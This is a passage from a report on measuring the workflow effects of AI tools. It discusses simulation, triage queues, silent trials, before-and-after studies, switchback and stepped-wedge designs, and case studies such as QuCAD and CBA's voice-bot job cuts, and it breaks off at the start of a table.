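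The study has some weaknesses as evidence of cause and effect. At four of the five systems, clinicians chose whether to have a scribe, and those who did may have differed from those who didn't in ways that changed over time. In the raw figures, weekly visits fell in both groups, by about 1.5 among clinicians who got a scribe and 1.8 among the others, so the "extra" visits are a smaller decline. Rotenstein and colleagues also didn't measure what clinicians did with the time they saved. A randomised trial in Wisconsin (see the section on stepped-wedge trials) avoids the problem of clinicians choosing for themselves.

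Besides making room for extra visits, a scribe may help clinicians finish records sooner. In *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, a before-and-after comparison, clinicians with a scribe cut their median note time by half a minute per appointment. Their median time to close a visit's record fell from 24.4 hours to 17.3, while it rose slightly in the control group. The half minute saved on each note can't account for a seven-hour drop. Perhaps more clinicians finished a note straight after the visit instead of leaving it for later. The clinicians with a scribe also started out slower than the control group, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. If a referral or a bill has to wait for the finished note, closing the record seven hours sooner could matter more than saving half a minute of writing.

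### The Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) tried to cut staff on the basis of a reduction in calls. In June, it introduced a voice bot on its customer enquiries line. According to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*, the bot identified what a caller wanted and passed the call to a specialist where necessary. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that in July the bank told the Finance Sector Union it would cut 90 jobs, 45 of which it linked to the bot.

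The bank argued that the bot had reduced the number of calls reaching staff, but the union's members disagreed. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* describes rising call volumes, offers of overtime and team leaders answering phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal.

In August, the bank reversed the decision and apologised. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant (*CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*). The union said managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that calls would keep rising for several months. The 45 employees could stay, move to another job in the bank or leave with a payment.

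The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* cites an Australian Financial Review report that the bank said calls had fallen by 2,000 a week, then later conceded that they had risen. Both statements could be true if the bank's bot handled 2,000 calls a week while demand grew by more than that. The bank didn't explain the rise in its statement, so the case isn't evidence that the bot caused it by making people ring back.

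Even without any rise in demand, diverting 2,000 calls a week seems too little to justify cutting 45 jobs. If each employee spent 30 hours a week on calls, 45 employees would cover 1,350 hours, and the diverted calls would have to average about 40 minutes each to account for that time. At six minutes each, 2,000 calls are about 200 hours of work, or seven people. The bank may have counted other reductions in work, such as shorter calls when the bot sent customers to the right specialist. It would then have needed to measure how long the remaining calls took, since it expected the bot to remove the simple ones.

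## Simulating the workflow before deployment

The waiting formulas assume a steady stream of cases and a fixed team. In most operations, demand changes during the day, staff work in shifts, and one case needs several things at once. An emergency patient may need a nurse, a treatment room, a doctor and then a bed on a ward, and if no bed is free, the patient stays in the treatment room. No simple formula covers all of this, but an evaluator can model the operation in software and run it with and without the AI tool. The usual method is discrete-event simulation. *Could a hand-held, visual electrophysiology device theoretically reduce diagnostic waiting times*, a study of eye tests in the NHS, describes healthcare in such a simulation as a series of queues and activities.

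### How the simulation runs

The patients or scans that move through the simulation are called entities. An event is anything that changes the situation at a particular moment, such as an arrival or the end of a reading. The program keeps a calendar of future events and jumps from each one to the next.

In an example calculated for this report, scan A arrives at 9:00. The radiologist is free, so the program starts the reading, draws a reading time of 10 minutes and enters "A finished" in the calendar at 9:10. Three more scans join the queue before then. At 9:10, the program uses the queue's rule to pick the next scan. The table compares two rules, assuming that every reading takes 10 minutes and an AI tool flags scan D.

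| Scan | Arrives | Wait, in order of arrival | Wait, flagged scans first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9:00 | 0 minutes | 0 minutes |
| B | 9:03 | 7 minutes | 17 minutes |
| C | 9:05 | 15 minutes | 25 minutes |
| D (flagged) | 9:08 | 22 minutes | 2 minutes |

The waits add up to 44 minutes under both rules. A full simulation repeats this for thousands of cases. It's best to run the same simulated cases through both versions, so that neither gets an easier day. The simulation can represent a shift change as another event in the calendar, and a bed shortage as a rule that a patient can't leave the treatment room until a bed is free.

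### Inputs, repeated runs and checks

Aram, Vural and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machine Learning-Guided Proactive Full Capacity Protocols Mitigate Emergency Department Overcrowding?*, simulated a large emergency department in the southeastern United States. When the waiting room gets crowded, the simulated hospital opens ten hallway beds, brings in five temporary nurses and cancels transfers from elsewhere. These measures take three hours to arrange. The researchers wanted to know whether starting earlier would help, using a machine-learning forecast of how many people would be waiting in six hours' time.

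A simulation needs arrival rates, the time each activity takes, staff schedules and the share of patients who follow each route. Aram and colleagues estimated these from 308,196 visits. An evaluator should use the full distribution of service times rather than the average. Some records lack some of these inputs. *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (2026) uses a database that tracks patients' conditions but contains no queue logs or staff schedules, so the researchers took arrivals, service times and capacities from published ranges and their own scenarios. A hospital's logs also lack reading times with a tool it hasn't installed yet.

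A simulation usually starts with an empty department, which makes the first waits too short. Aram and colleagues discarded the first 72 hours as a warm-up period. A simulation of a clinic that starts each morning with an empty waiting room needs no warm-up.

**Repeated runs.** A single simulated year might be a bad one by chance, so Aram and colleagues ran each scenario ten times with different random numbers. Patients in the same run are not independent because they share a queue, so the evaluator treats each run as one observation. With ten runs, the 95% confidence interval is the average of the runs plus or minus 2.26 × s/√10, where s is the standard deviation between runs.

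**Checking against theory.** A simulator should reproduce cases with a known answer. For example, the earlier single-worker queue with five arrivals an hour should give a mean wait of about 50 minutes. If it doesn't, the program has a bug to fix before the evaluator adds the shifts and beds.

**Checking against past data.** In Aram and colleagues' simulation, the average stay was 330.0 minutes, compared with 329.3 at the hospital, and the spread of stays looked similar. This is a fairly lenient test, because a model that makes triage too fast and treatment too slow can still get the average right. It's harder to match waits hour by hour, or to reproduce what happened after an earlier staffing change.

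**Varying uncertain inputs.** The researchers also tried faster and slower activation, more and fewer beds, and other rules for ending the measures. If a conclusion changes when an input varies within its plausible range, the evaluator has to measure that input more accurately.

Starting early reduced the time the department spent above its crowding threshold, by about 5% at the middle setting. The average stay fell by about four minutes and the average wait by less than one minute, but neither change was statistically significant. More simulation runs can show whether such small differences are real within the model. Forty runs would roughly halve the confidence interval and require only more computer time.

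More runs would not fix the model's assumptions, though. Aram and colleagues trained the forecast on waiting-room numbers that the simulator produced, and real crowding may be harder to predict. They calculated the crowding threshold from the previous 48 hours, so a department that was packed all week could count as uncrowded. They also assumed that the extra beds and nurses always arrive on schedule.

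### QuCAD's test in Chicago

A hospital that already uses an AI tool can provide a harder test, because an evaluator can compare the simulated effect with the observed one. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for QuCAD, an FDA simulator based on the priority queue described in the section on AI triage. The tool was BriefCase, made by Aidoc, which had no part in the study. BriefCase flags CT scans that may show a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs.

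The researchers used 11,252 scans from the University of Chicago, 4,694 from before the hospital introduced the tool and 6,558 from after. They measured the time from the end of the scan to the first radiologist's report for the 1,683 scans that showed a clot.

| Scans with a clot | Working hours | Nights, weekends and holidays |
|---|---|---|
| Mean turnaround before AI | 68.9 minutes | 44.8 minutes |
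| Mean turnaround with AI | 46.7 minutes | 42.0 minutes |
| Observed saving (95% confidence interval) | 22.2 minutes (5.9 to 38.6) | 2.8 minutes (−11.1 to 16.7) |
| Predicted saving (95% range) | 29.6 minutes (23.2 to 38.1) | 2.1 minutes (1.8 to 2.6) |

Thompson and colleagues conclude that the predictions agree with the observations, because each predicted range lies inside the observed confidence interval. The intervals are so wide that this is easy to achieve. A prediction of no saving outside working hours would also have fallen inside the interval, because the observed saving there was not statistically significant. The difference between the two observed savings, about 19 minutes, could also be due to chance.

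The prediction also depends heavily on staffing, which the records didn't show. The hospital's radiologists said three or four people were usually available to read these scans. The researchers ran QuCAD with two to five readers, and the predictions in the table assume three. With four, the predicted saving in working hours is close to zero. The match is therefore evidence that QuCAD can reproduce the result with a plausible number of readers. This is weaker evidence than a correct prediction made from a known number.

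Reading times were uncertain too. The hospital's system recorded when a radiologist closed a case but not when she opened it, so Thompson and colleagues used the gap between closures. They included only residents (doctors in training), because senior radiologists often do other work between cases. They also dropped gaps of more than an hour and days with fewer than 30 cases. The resulting averages were 12.1 minutes for scans with a clot and 6.15 minutes for everything else on the list, most of which the tool doesn't examine.

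The next table shows how much small errors in these inputs matter. The figures, calculated for this report, use the study's working-hours inputs and the standard formula for a queue with several workers.

| Inputs | Utilisation | Mean wait without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Three radiologists, reading times as estimated | 95% | 36 minutes |
| Three radiologists, reading 5% faster | 90% | 16 minutes |
| Three radiologists, reading 5% slower | 99.5% | About 7 hours |
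| Four radiologists, reading times as estimated | 71% | 2 minutes |

The seven-hour figure is a long-run average that the queue wouldn't reach in a nine-hour working day. Still, triage can't save more time than the wait itself, so a 5% error in reading time could halve the saving or multiply it. QuCAD's predicted range of 23.2 to 38.1 minutes reflects only random variation between simulation runs, so the true uncertainty is much larger.

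An error of 5% is quite possible, because the time between closures includes any time the resident spends waiting for work. In working hours, a new case arrived every 2.17 minutes on average. If three radiologists share those cases equally and keep up, each closes one every 6.5 minutes, however fast they read. The estimate of 6.15 minutes is close to this figure, so the method could make a department with spare capacity look almost fully occupied.

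The timestamps were also unreliable, and the researchers excluded 5,327 of the 16,579 scans, almost a third, because the report appeared to be finished before the scan was. Staff had entered the end of the scan by hand, sometimes late, while the computer recorded the time of the report. A late entry is more likely to produce an impossible time when the report is quick, so the remaining scans probably overstate the average turnaround. Thompson and colleagues argue that this hardly affects the time saved because they applied the same rule to both periods, but that is true only if the rule removed similar scans from each. If the tool led to many very fast reports, the rule would have removed more of them from the second period and hidden part of the benefit.

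The turnaround times themselves are also worth comparing, not only the savings. The same formula predicts that before AI, scans with a clot took about 48 minutes in working hours and 15 minutes at other times. The hospital recorded 69 and 45 minutes. The exclusions may explain part of the gap, and radiologists may have been busy with tasks that the model leaves out. If triage has no effect on the missing time, that time cancels out when the evaluator subtracts the turnaround after AI from the turnaround before it, but if the missing time is extra queueing, QuCAD matched the saving for the wrong reason.

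In the before-and-after data, any of several differences between the two periods could have changed turnaround times without AI. The first period lasted 23 months and the second 29, ending in April 2022, so most of the second fell during the Covid-19 pandemic. The share of scans with a clot rose from 13.3% to 16.2%, the share from outpatients fell from 11% to 7%, and the number of people reading the scans rose from 63 to 72.

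The test still supports using QuCAD to work out when triage could help, because both the model and the records show a larger saving in the busier hours. A hospital that wants to estimate the saving in minutes should first count the radiologists reading in each hour of the week and record when they open cases.

### Several tools in one queue

Hospitals increasingly run several triage tools at once. The FDA had cleared more than 87 of these tools by late 2025, according to *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*. The paper introduces multi-QuCAD, an extended simulator that puts every simulated scan through two parallel departments, one with the tools and one without, and compares the wait times.

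Its main example covers three brain emergencies. A blocked large artery shows up on one type of CT scan. Subdural and subarachnoid haemorrhages, which are bleeds in different places around the brain, show up on another. Tools exist for the blocked artery and the subdural bleed but not for the subarachnoid bleed. The department can put all flagged scans in a single priority queue, or rank them so that suspected blocked arteries come first.

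The table, calculated for this report, uses the paper's figures for prevalence and accuracy. It assumes one radiologist who is busy 80% of the time, takes 30 minutes on average to read a scan, and interrupts the reading when a more urgent scan arrives.

| Mean wait in minutes | No tools | Artery tool only | Both tools, one fast lane | Both tools, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked artery | 120 | 11 | 18 | 13 |
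| Subdural bleed | 120 | 127 | 16 | 18 |
| Subarachnoid bleed | 120 | 127 | 144 | 144 |

The second tool cuts the wait for subdural bleeds by almost two hours, but patients with a subarachnoid bleed, which the paper ranks as more urgent, wait 17 minutes longer than with the first tool alone. An evaluation that covered only the two conditions with a tool would miss this delay. Ranking the flagged scans doesn't help these patients, because it only reorders scans that are already ahead of theirs.

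A less accurate subdural tool can accidentally help patients with subarachnoid bleeds. The tool also examines their scans, so each false alarm on one moves a patient up the list. With enough false alarms in the simulations, the tool shortened these patients' waits instead of lengthening them, but saved less time for subdural patients.

The researchers checked the simulator against formulas, and most results agreed to within 10%. Differences reached 25% when the conditions had different reading times, which the formulas handle less well. Nobody has compared multi-QuCAD with a real department that uses several tools, because the comparison would require the hospital to know every condition on its list and when a radiologist opened each scan. The researchers found no published figures for how often hospitals use each type of scan, so they assumed a split of 30% to 70%. The FDA's *Catalog of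 Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* has listed the program since May 2026 as a way for developers to estimate time savings and delays.

### A worklist re-sorted on paper

Some studies use "simulation" for something much simpler. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies*, Aslam, Phillips and colleagues (2026) ran a tool from Ibex, a company that employs several of the researchers, on 848 stomach biopsies from three Welsh health boards. Pathologists reported the cases without AI, and the researchers then compared the tool's findings with each case's original place on the urgent or routine list.

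The tool flagged all 40 cancers, including six on the routine list. The median turnaround for routine cases was up to 26 working days, depending on the health board. Aslam and colleagues assumed that with AI, these six cases would have gone to the front of the reading queue on "Day 1". The study is good evidence that the tool can find cancers on the routine list, but much weaker evidence of how many days the patients would gain, because the calculation doesn't model arrivals, pathologists or the queue.

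The two times start at different points. The 26 days run from the biopsy to the signed report, while Day 1 begins when the laboratory has scanned the slide. Any delay in transporting and preparing the tissue counts towards only the first figure, and AI can't shorten it.

The front of the queue would also be crowded. The tool flagged about 185 of the 848 cases (22%), made up of cancers, other important findings and false alarms. The health boards already gave priority to urgent cases, which had median turnarounds of 9 to 15 working days. If a flag only moved a routine case to the urgent list, the medians suggest that its turnaround would be 5 to 12.5 working days shorter, depending on the health board. Pathologists could shorten it further by reading flagged cases before other urgent ones, but those other patients would then wait longer.

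Aslam and colleagues also removed unusually long and short turnaround times before calculating the medians, to exclude cases such as patient-requested holds. That may be reasonable for describing a typical case, but triage should prevent unusually long waits, such as a cancer staying on the routine list for months.

Preventing a missed diagnosis would take more than a faster reading. One pathologist had reported a routine biopsy as a benign ulcer, and colleagues found the cancer only when they looked again after the tool flagged it. Moving that case up the list might have produced the same wrong report sooner, unless the tool's markings had changed the pathologist's mind.

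A discrete-event simulation could include most of this. The paper gives the weekly number of cases on each list. The health boards would have to add the pathologists' hours, the time each biopsy takes to read, and timestamps for the laboratory steps.

### Alerts that someone has to act on

In QuCAD, the radiologist eventually reads every flagged scan, but many other alerts have an effect only if a doctor notices them and a specialist has a free appointment. *APLUS* (Wornow, Gyang Ross and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simulator for such cases. Its worked example is screening at Stanford for peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries in the limbs that doctors often miss because about half of patients have no symptoms.

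APLUS's *Tutorial (PAD)* compares two ways of using the same prediction. In one, a team of nurses reviews each day's predictions together and follows up the patients with the highest risk. In the other, an alert appears during the patient's visit and the doctor may ignore it. Both send patients to a specialist with a limited number of appointments. The simulation gives each outcome a value for the patient's quality of life, and calculates the workflow's benefit as a share of what would be possible without any limits.

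In the tutorial's example settings, doctors read 80% of alerts and order the follow-up test for 95% of those patients, and 80% of the patients they refer seek an appointment. Even if the model and the test were perfect, only 61% of the patients who need the specialist would seek an appointment (0.80 × 0.95 × 0.80). If doctors read 4% of alerts, in line with the worst override rate the tutorial cites, the figure would be 3%. About 245 patients visit the clinic each week, and the specialist can see six of them, two a day on three days. Once the workflow refers more than six patients a week, a better model can help only by changing who gets the appointments.

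Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* that limited capacity can reverse the ranking of two models. They simulated alerts for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, using data from eight New York hospitals. The usual score for such models is the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. When each model used its best threshold for raising an alert, one with an AUC of 0.806 led to care for up to 22.8% more of the patients who needed it than one with an AUC of 0.826. The AUC averages over all thresholds, but a team with limited capacity uses only some of those thresholds.

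The best threshold also depends on capacity. In an example from Chan and colleagues, 60% of people ask for a service if the model flags them, and 10% ask if it doesn't. With 100 people and 40 places, the organisation should flag the 60 with the highest scores, which fills every place. With ten places, it should flag only 30, because more requests would crowd out the people who need the service most.

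Both simulations treat human behaviour as a fixed probability. In APLUS, doctors ignore alerts at random. Real doctors may ignore more of them on busy days or after a run of false alarms, so the benefit could disappear just when the clinic is under most pressure. An evaluator can make the probability depend on queue length, but needs data on how staff respond to longer queues.

### Simulating the employees

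Vaid and Whillans (2026), in *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy*, propose filling this gap with AI. A large language model would simulate each consenting employee, using personnel records, questionnaires and possibly data from workplace software. A company could then try three ways of introducing an AI tool on the same simulated staff and observe how trust, engagement and use of the tool change over successive workdays. Vaid and Whillans see this as a way to choose what to pilot, and don't suggest that it could replace the pilot.

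They propose checking that simulated employees match real ones in the average level of measures such as engagement, how much these vary within a person, how they correlate and how gradually they change. They also propose checking that the simulation reproduces the known effects of past changes in organisations. This last check matters most, because a simulation could describe a normal working week very well and still be wrong about what happens when a new tool arrives.

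A fair test of the simulation would use rollouts that are unpublished or took place after the language model's training, because the model could repeat a well-known result from its training data without being able to predict a new one. Evaluators should record the forecasts in advance and check that they beat a simple guess, such as assuming that the next tool will have the same effect as the last one. They should count rollouts rather than simulated employees, because 5,000 simulated employees in one company still provide only one test of how well the method predicts a rollout's overall effect.

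Trust and engagement are less useful for evaluating a workflow than the inputs to the queue: how long staff check each output, how many alerts they follow and whether they check less when they're busy. The earlier study at Penda's Kenyan clinics would have been a good test, because the software was at first too slow to be much use. A simulation based on the officers' personalities would probably have missed that problem unless it also included how long the advice took to appear.

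Vaid and Whillans don't report comparing the method's forecasts with a real rollout, so it remains a proposal. It also raises problems that a simulated queue doesn't. Employees who agree to take part may trust management more than those who refuse, which would make a rollout look easier than it is. Managers could also misuse the predictions to judge individuals, so the paper recommends designing the system so its results can't be used in performance reviews. A team that only needs to know how long people take to check a draft can get a better answer by timing a few dozen checks.

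## Choosing a comparison: silent running, before and after, or randomisation

A simulation only predicts a tool's effect. Measuring that effect requires comparing work done with the tool to work done without it. Silent running is the weakest option, because the tool runs without anyone using its output, but it is cheap and safe and should usually come first. A before-and-after comparison measures a real change but can't separate the tool's effect from the effects of everything else that changed. Randomisation can separate them if the evaluator randomises the right thing.

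### Silent running

In silent running, also called shadow mode, the model processes live cases but staff don't see its output. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, this shows whether the data arrive reliably, how much data is missing, and whether delays or the number of alerts would make the tool impractical.

Silent running also measures a model's accuracy without letting its predictions affect the outcome. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model at London's Great Ormond Street Hospital that predicted the length of 1,052 heart admissions over six months, with the predictions hidden from clinicians. If staff had seen that a child would probably stay ten days, they might have planned the discharge for day ten and made the prediction come true.

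*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) describes how seven NHS trusts in Greater Manchester used silent running to choose their settings. The software checks chest X-rays for 124 findings, and each hospital has to decide which of them should move an X-ray up the queue. In June and July 2024, the software processed 13,802 X-rays requested by family doctors. The researchers also ran it on older X-rays from 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer, and compared three lists of findings. The last column is calculated for this report.

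| Findings that give priority | X-rays flagged | Known cancers flagged | Flags per day, all seven trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18, with the strongest link to cancer | 10.8% | 90.8% | 25 |
| 32, chosen by clinicians using the data | 21.6% | 95.9% | 50 |
| 41, all that might need priority | 37.9% | 97.3% | 87 |

Bramley and colleagues assume that 1% of the referred patients, or 138 people, had a detectable cancer. On that assumption, going from 18 findings to 32 catches about seven more cancers, with about 210 extra flags for each. Going from 32 to 41 catches about two more, with over 1,100 extra flags for each. The clinicians' choice of 32 therefore looks sensible.

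The priority-queue formulas can also take the flagged share directly as an input. In the busy one-radiologist department from the section on AI triage, unflagged cases would wait an average of 56, 63 or 78 minutes under the three lists, compared with 50 without triage.

The accuracy figures need some caution. The 95.9% applies only to cancers where the original report described an abnormality, because the researchers left out the rest. The clinicians also chose the list using the same data that produced its score, and staff from the software's maker, Annalise.ai, took part in the study.

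Silent running can't show whether anyone gets a report sooner, because the flags are hidden from staff. Once staff can see the flags, they might ignore them or spend longer on flagged X-rays than on others. Bramley and colleagues leave the effect on reporting times to later studies. *High Time for Pathology AI* warns that silent running can suggest workflow benefits but can't directly establish that AI reduces workload or reporting time.

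Evaluators could still learn more from a silent trial by recording when staff open and finish each case alongside the hidden flags. They would then know how long flagged cases wait when staff can't see the flags. If that wait is already only two hours, perhaps because doctors marked the same cases as urgent, showing staff the flags can save at most two hours. Few silent trials seem to examine the workflow like this. In *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, Tikhomirov and colleagues found 75 silent trials from 2015 to 2025. Most reported technical scores such as the AUC, and relatively few discussed how staff would interact with the tool. The review found no formal guidelines for running a silent trial in healthcare.

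### Before and after: the Singapore study

In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists at Changi General Hospital in Singapore first reported 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival, as part of their normal work. After a four-week break, they reported the same X-rays again with two AI tools, one that put urgent X-rays first and one that drafted a report from the AI's findings. The mean turnaround time was 876 minutes without AI and 82 minutes with it, a drop of 91%.

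All eight radiologists worked without AI first, so any other difference between the sessions also counts towards the 91%. Some may have remembered a few of the X-rays, although four weeks is probably long enough to forget most of them. A bigger problem is that the first session was live work, while the second used saved images of patients who already had a report, so a radiologist who spotted a collapsed lung didn't have to phone the ward.

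The way turnaround time was measured is an even bigger problem. The clock started when the radiologist began the reading session, not when the patient had the X-ray. If the eight radiologists shared the X-rays evenly, each had about 132. Only a quarter of readings took four minutes or more. Even at four minutes per X-ray, a radiologist reading without a break would have finished the last one after about nine hours and the average one after four and a half. Most of the 876 minutes (14.6 hours) was therefore probably spent on something else, such as other work or sleep. The 82 minutes in the second session is about what 132 readings in a row would give, at a little over a minute each. Sridharan and colleagues themselves warn against interpreting their turnaround times as patients' waiting times.

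The hospital's image archive timed the first session and the AI platform timed the second. The archive seems to have recorded only whole minutes, which is a coarse measure for readings that typically take two minutes.

Because the radiologists got both tools at once, the study can't show how much each contributed. Triage is unlikely to explain the lower average, since it mainly shortens the wait for some cases by lengthening it for others. The drafting tool and the differences between the sessions are likelier explanations. Sridharan and colleagues suggest a factorial design for future studies, in which some radiologists would get only triage, some only the drafting tool, some both and some neither.

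The most reliable result is the comparison within the AI session, where the same radiologists read both critical and normal X-rays. The median turnaround was 19 minutes for critical X-rays and 64 for normal ones, whereas in the first session turnaround didn't differ significantly between urgency categories. This shows that the radiologists followed the new order and reached critical cases earlier, although only 28 X-rays were critical. The comparison doesn't measure how many minutes a patient would gain in live use.

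Reading probably also got faster. The median reading time fell from two minutes to 32 seconds. That drop seems too large for rounding or memory to explain entirely, but the true saving could be much smaller. For X-rays that the AI classed as normal, the median was 12 seconds. The radiologists removed at least one of the AI's findings in 47% of all cases, so they weren't simply accepting its drafts. But the study didn't compare the accuracy of the reports, so nobody knows whether 12 seconds was enough.

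Before-and-after comparisons also tend to overstate the benefit of tools that managers buy in a crisis. A department that installs AI triage after its worst winter would probably have shorter waits in spring anyway. A long series of earlier measurements makes this error easier to spot, and comparison with a similar department that doesn't have the tool helps to correct it. Randomising when or where staff use the tool is better than either.

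### Randomising cases in a shared queue

Randomising individual cases, as drug trials usually randomise patients, gives an evaluator the largest sample. In a shared queue, though, it can give the wrong answer because one case's treatment changes the results of others, a problem called interference.

The next table, calculated for this report, uses the same busy department. A trial randomly assigns half the cases to AI triage, and the software can flag only those.

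| Mean wait in minutes | Assigned to triage | Not assigned | Effect the trial would show | Effect of triage for all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 45.1 | 54.9 | 9.7 shorter | None |
| Cases with the disease | 6.2 | 54.9 | 48.6 shorter | 42.4 shorter |
| Cases without the disease | 49.5 | 54.9 | 5.4 shorter | 4.7 longer |

The trial would show a saving of 9.7 minutes, although the average over all cases is still 50 minutes. Flagged cases move ahead of the control group, which then waits almost five minutes longer than it would without the trial. The triage group's wait falls by the same amount, and the trial's result adds the two changes together. For patients without the disease, the result even has the direction of the effect wrong. A smaller pilot, with only 5% of cases assigned to triage, would still show a saving of about nine minutes.

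Interference can also hide a benefit. The earlier tool cut the average case from ten minutes to nine and the mean wait from 50 minutes to 27. If the radiologist uses it for only a random half of the cases and takes all cases in order of arrival, both groups wait about 36 minutes. The trial would show that the tool saves a minute of reading time but no waiting time.

Something similar happened at Netflix, which limited the data rate of its videos during the Covid-19 pandemic to ease internet congestion. Spang, Hannan and colleagues (2021), in *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks*, tested the limit on two very similar network links, applying it to 95% of the traffic on one and 5% on the other. Within each link, limited videos had about 5% lower throughput (the speed at which data arrives) than unlimited ones. But limited videos on the first link had 12% higher throughput than unlimited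 videos on the second. The limit had relieved congestion for all the videos on the link, including the unlimited ones, so comparing the two groups within a link missed the benefit. Network traffic differs from a hospital queue, but the example is useful because few studies have measured the same change with both kinds of comparison.

Limited staff can weaken a trial too. Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions*, model programmes whose participants sometimes need help from a small team. One example is a Kenyan service that contacts tuberculosis patients who stop confirming that they have taken their medicine. If investigators enrol more patients without hiring more staff, the patients wait longer for help and the programme's effect shrinks. Beyond some point, enrolling more patients reduces the trial's statistical power. The same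 could happen with AI alerts that all go to one nurse, so investigators should report how quickly staff responded as well as whether patients benefited.

### Randomising workers, days or sites

The remedy is to randomise units that don't share a queue. Larger units reduce interference, but there are fewer of them.

| Unit | Interference that remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Cases compete for the same staff | Biased waiting times |
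| Worker | Workers may share a list, and they talk to each other | Fewer units, and some workers are faster than others |
| Day or week | One period's backlog runs into the next | Many periods needed |
| Site | Little, unless patients or staff move between sites | Very few units, which may differ a lot |

Randomising workers suits outcomes such as the time a worker spends on a case, but not waiting times if everyone takes cases from one list. A radiologist who reads faster with AI takes more cases, so her colleagues' patients wait less too.

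For a single department, switching the tool on and off for everyone, known as a switchback experiment, is usually better than randomising individual cases. When the tool is on, it triages every case, so no case jumps ahead of a control case.

The cost is a much longer trial, because the evaluator has to count days instead of cases. For an average, the number of units needed in each group, at 80% power and the 5% significance level, is roughly

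n = 15.7 × (standard deviation)² / (difference)²

An example calculated for this report uses the tool that would cut the mean wait by 23 minutes. The standard deviation is 60 minutes for waits between cases and 40 minutes for daily averages between days, both roughly what chance alone would produce in this queue. If every case were independent, detecting that cut would take 107 cases per group, or less than two days' work in total. With days as the unit, it takes 48 days per group, or 96 in total. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) gives the general reason, which is that these experiments can produce many observations but relatively few independent treatment assignments.

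The 96-day figure also holds only if each day starts afresh. In a department that never closes, cases left over at midnight delay the next day's cases, whether or not the tool is on. This carry-over makes the difference between "on" and "off" days look smaller than it is. The example queue takes about a day to settle after a change, so daily switching would hide much of the effect. The evaluator could switch weekly and discard the first day of each week, but a year would then provide only 52 periods to compare. A department that clears its list every evening can switch daily.

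Hu and Wager (2022) show in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* that, to halve its error, a standard switchback has to run eight times as long if there is carry-over, compared with four times if there is none. Discarding the data from just after each switch reduces the eight to slightly more than four. Overly long periods are also wasteful. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) gives the example of a carry-over that lasts one minute, where hour-long periods would yield far less useful data than minute-long ones.

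Switching the AI on and off by day keeps the two groups of patients separate only in queues that clear between switches. LungIMPACT randomised days, but patients from "on" and "off" days probably still competed for the same CT slots weeks later.

Separate hospitals usually have separate queues at every step, but evaluators rarely have many hospitals to compare. There are only 20 ways to choose which three of six hospitals get the AI tool. Even if the tool had no effect, all three hospitals with it would do better than all three without it one time in 20, and they would do either all better or all worse one time in ten. A health system can get more information from the same hospitals by switching them to the tool at staggered times in random order, a design covered in the section on stepped-wedge trials.

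Another option is to randomise individuals and correct for interference with a model of the queue. *Experimenting Under Stochastic Congestion* (Li, Johari and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can work as well as a switchback, and its simulations suggest that it can be more precise. The paper develops the method for small price changes in a single-server queue, where customers decide whether to join. A hospital would need a different model for triage, and the result would depend on that model being right.

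### Unsanctioned use, spillover and model updates

Even with the right unit, the groups can become more alike during the trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for avoiding this and other problems. They mainly cover how AI affects people's performance, so they give little guidance on queues. Nobody has yet tested whether following them improves studies.

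People in the control group can use AI on their own. If 30% of them use a chatbot that helps as much as the official tool, the measured difference shrinks to 70% of the tool's full effect, and the trial needs about twice as many people to detect it. The guidelines recommend tracking actual use, for example with activity logs, and keeping people in their assigned groups for the main analysis.

Whether the smaller difference is wrong depends on the decision. If staff would use chatbots anyway, a hospital deciding whether to buy the official tool should want to know how much the tool adds beyond those chatbots. If staff in the control group started using them only because colleagues in the trial showed them how, the group no longer shows how the hospital would work without the tool.

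Spillover can happen even if the control group never opens the tool. In one of the guidelines' examples, an employee with an AI tool shares the templates it generates with teammates who don't have the tool. The teammates' work improves, so the tool's measured effect shrinks. Randomising whole teams reduces this problem, provided the analysis also treats teams as the units.

The guidelines also set a stricter threshold for new claims about AI's effects, a significance level of 0.5% instead of the usual 5%. At 80% power, this requires about 70% more data, so the 96-day trial would take over 160 days. That seems excessive for a hospital deciding whether to keep a cheap tool that it can switch off, but it is more reasonable when many other hospitals will rely on the result.

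A longer trial is also more likely to include a model update. The guidelines recommend fixing the model's version for the whole study, because a supplier can change a model without telling anyone. If that isn't possible, the evaluator should record when each version was in use and compare each version's "on" days with "off" days from the same weeks. A before-and-after comparison doesn't allow this, because it has no "off" days once the model is in use.

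## Running a stepped-wedge trial

A hospital group that has already decided to install an AI tool everywhere can still measure what the tool does, provided chance decides which site goes first. In a stepped-wedge trial, all sites start without the tool and switch to it at staggered, randomly ordered times. A small version looks like this:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
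|---|---|---|---|---|---|
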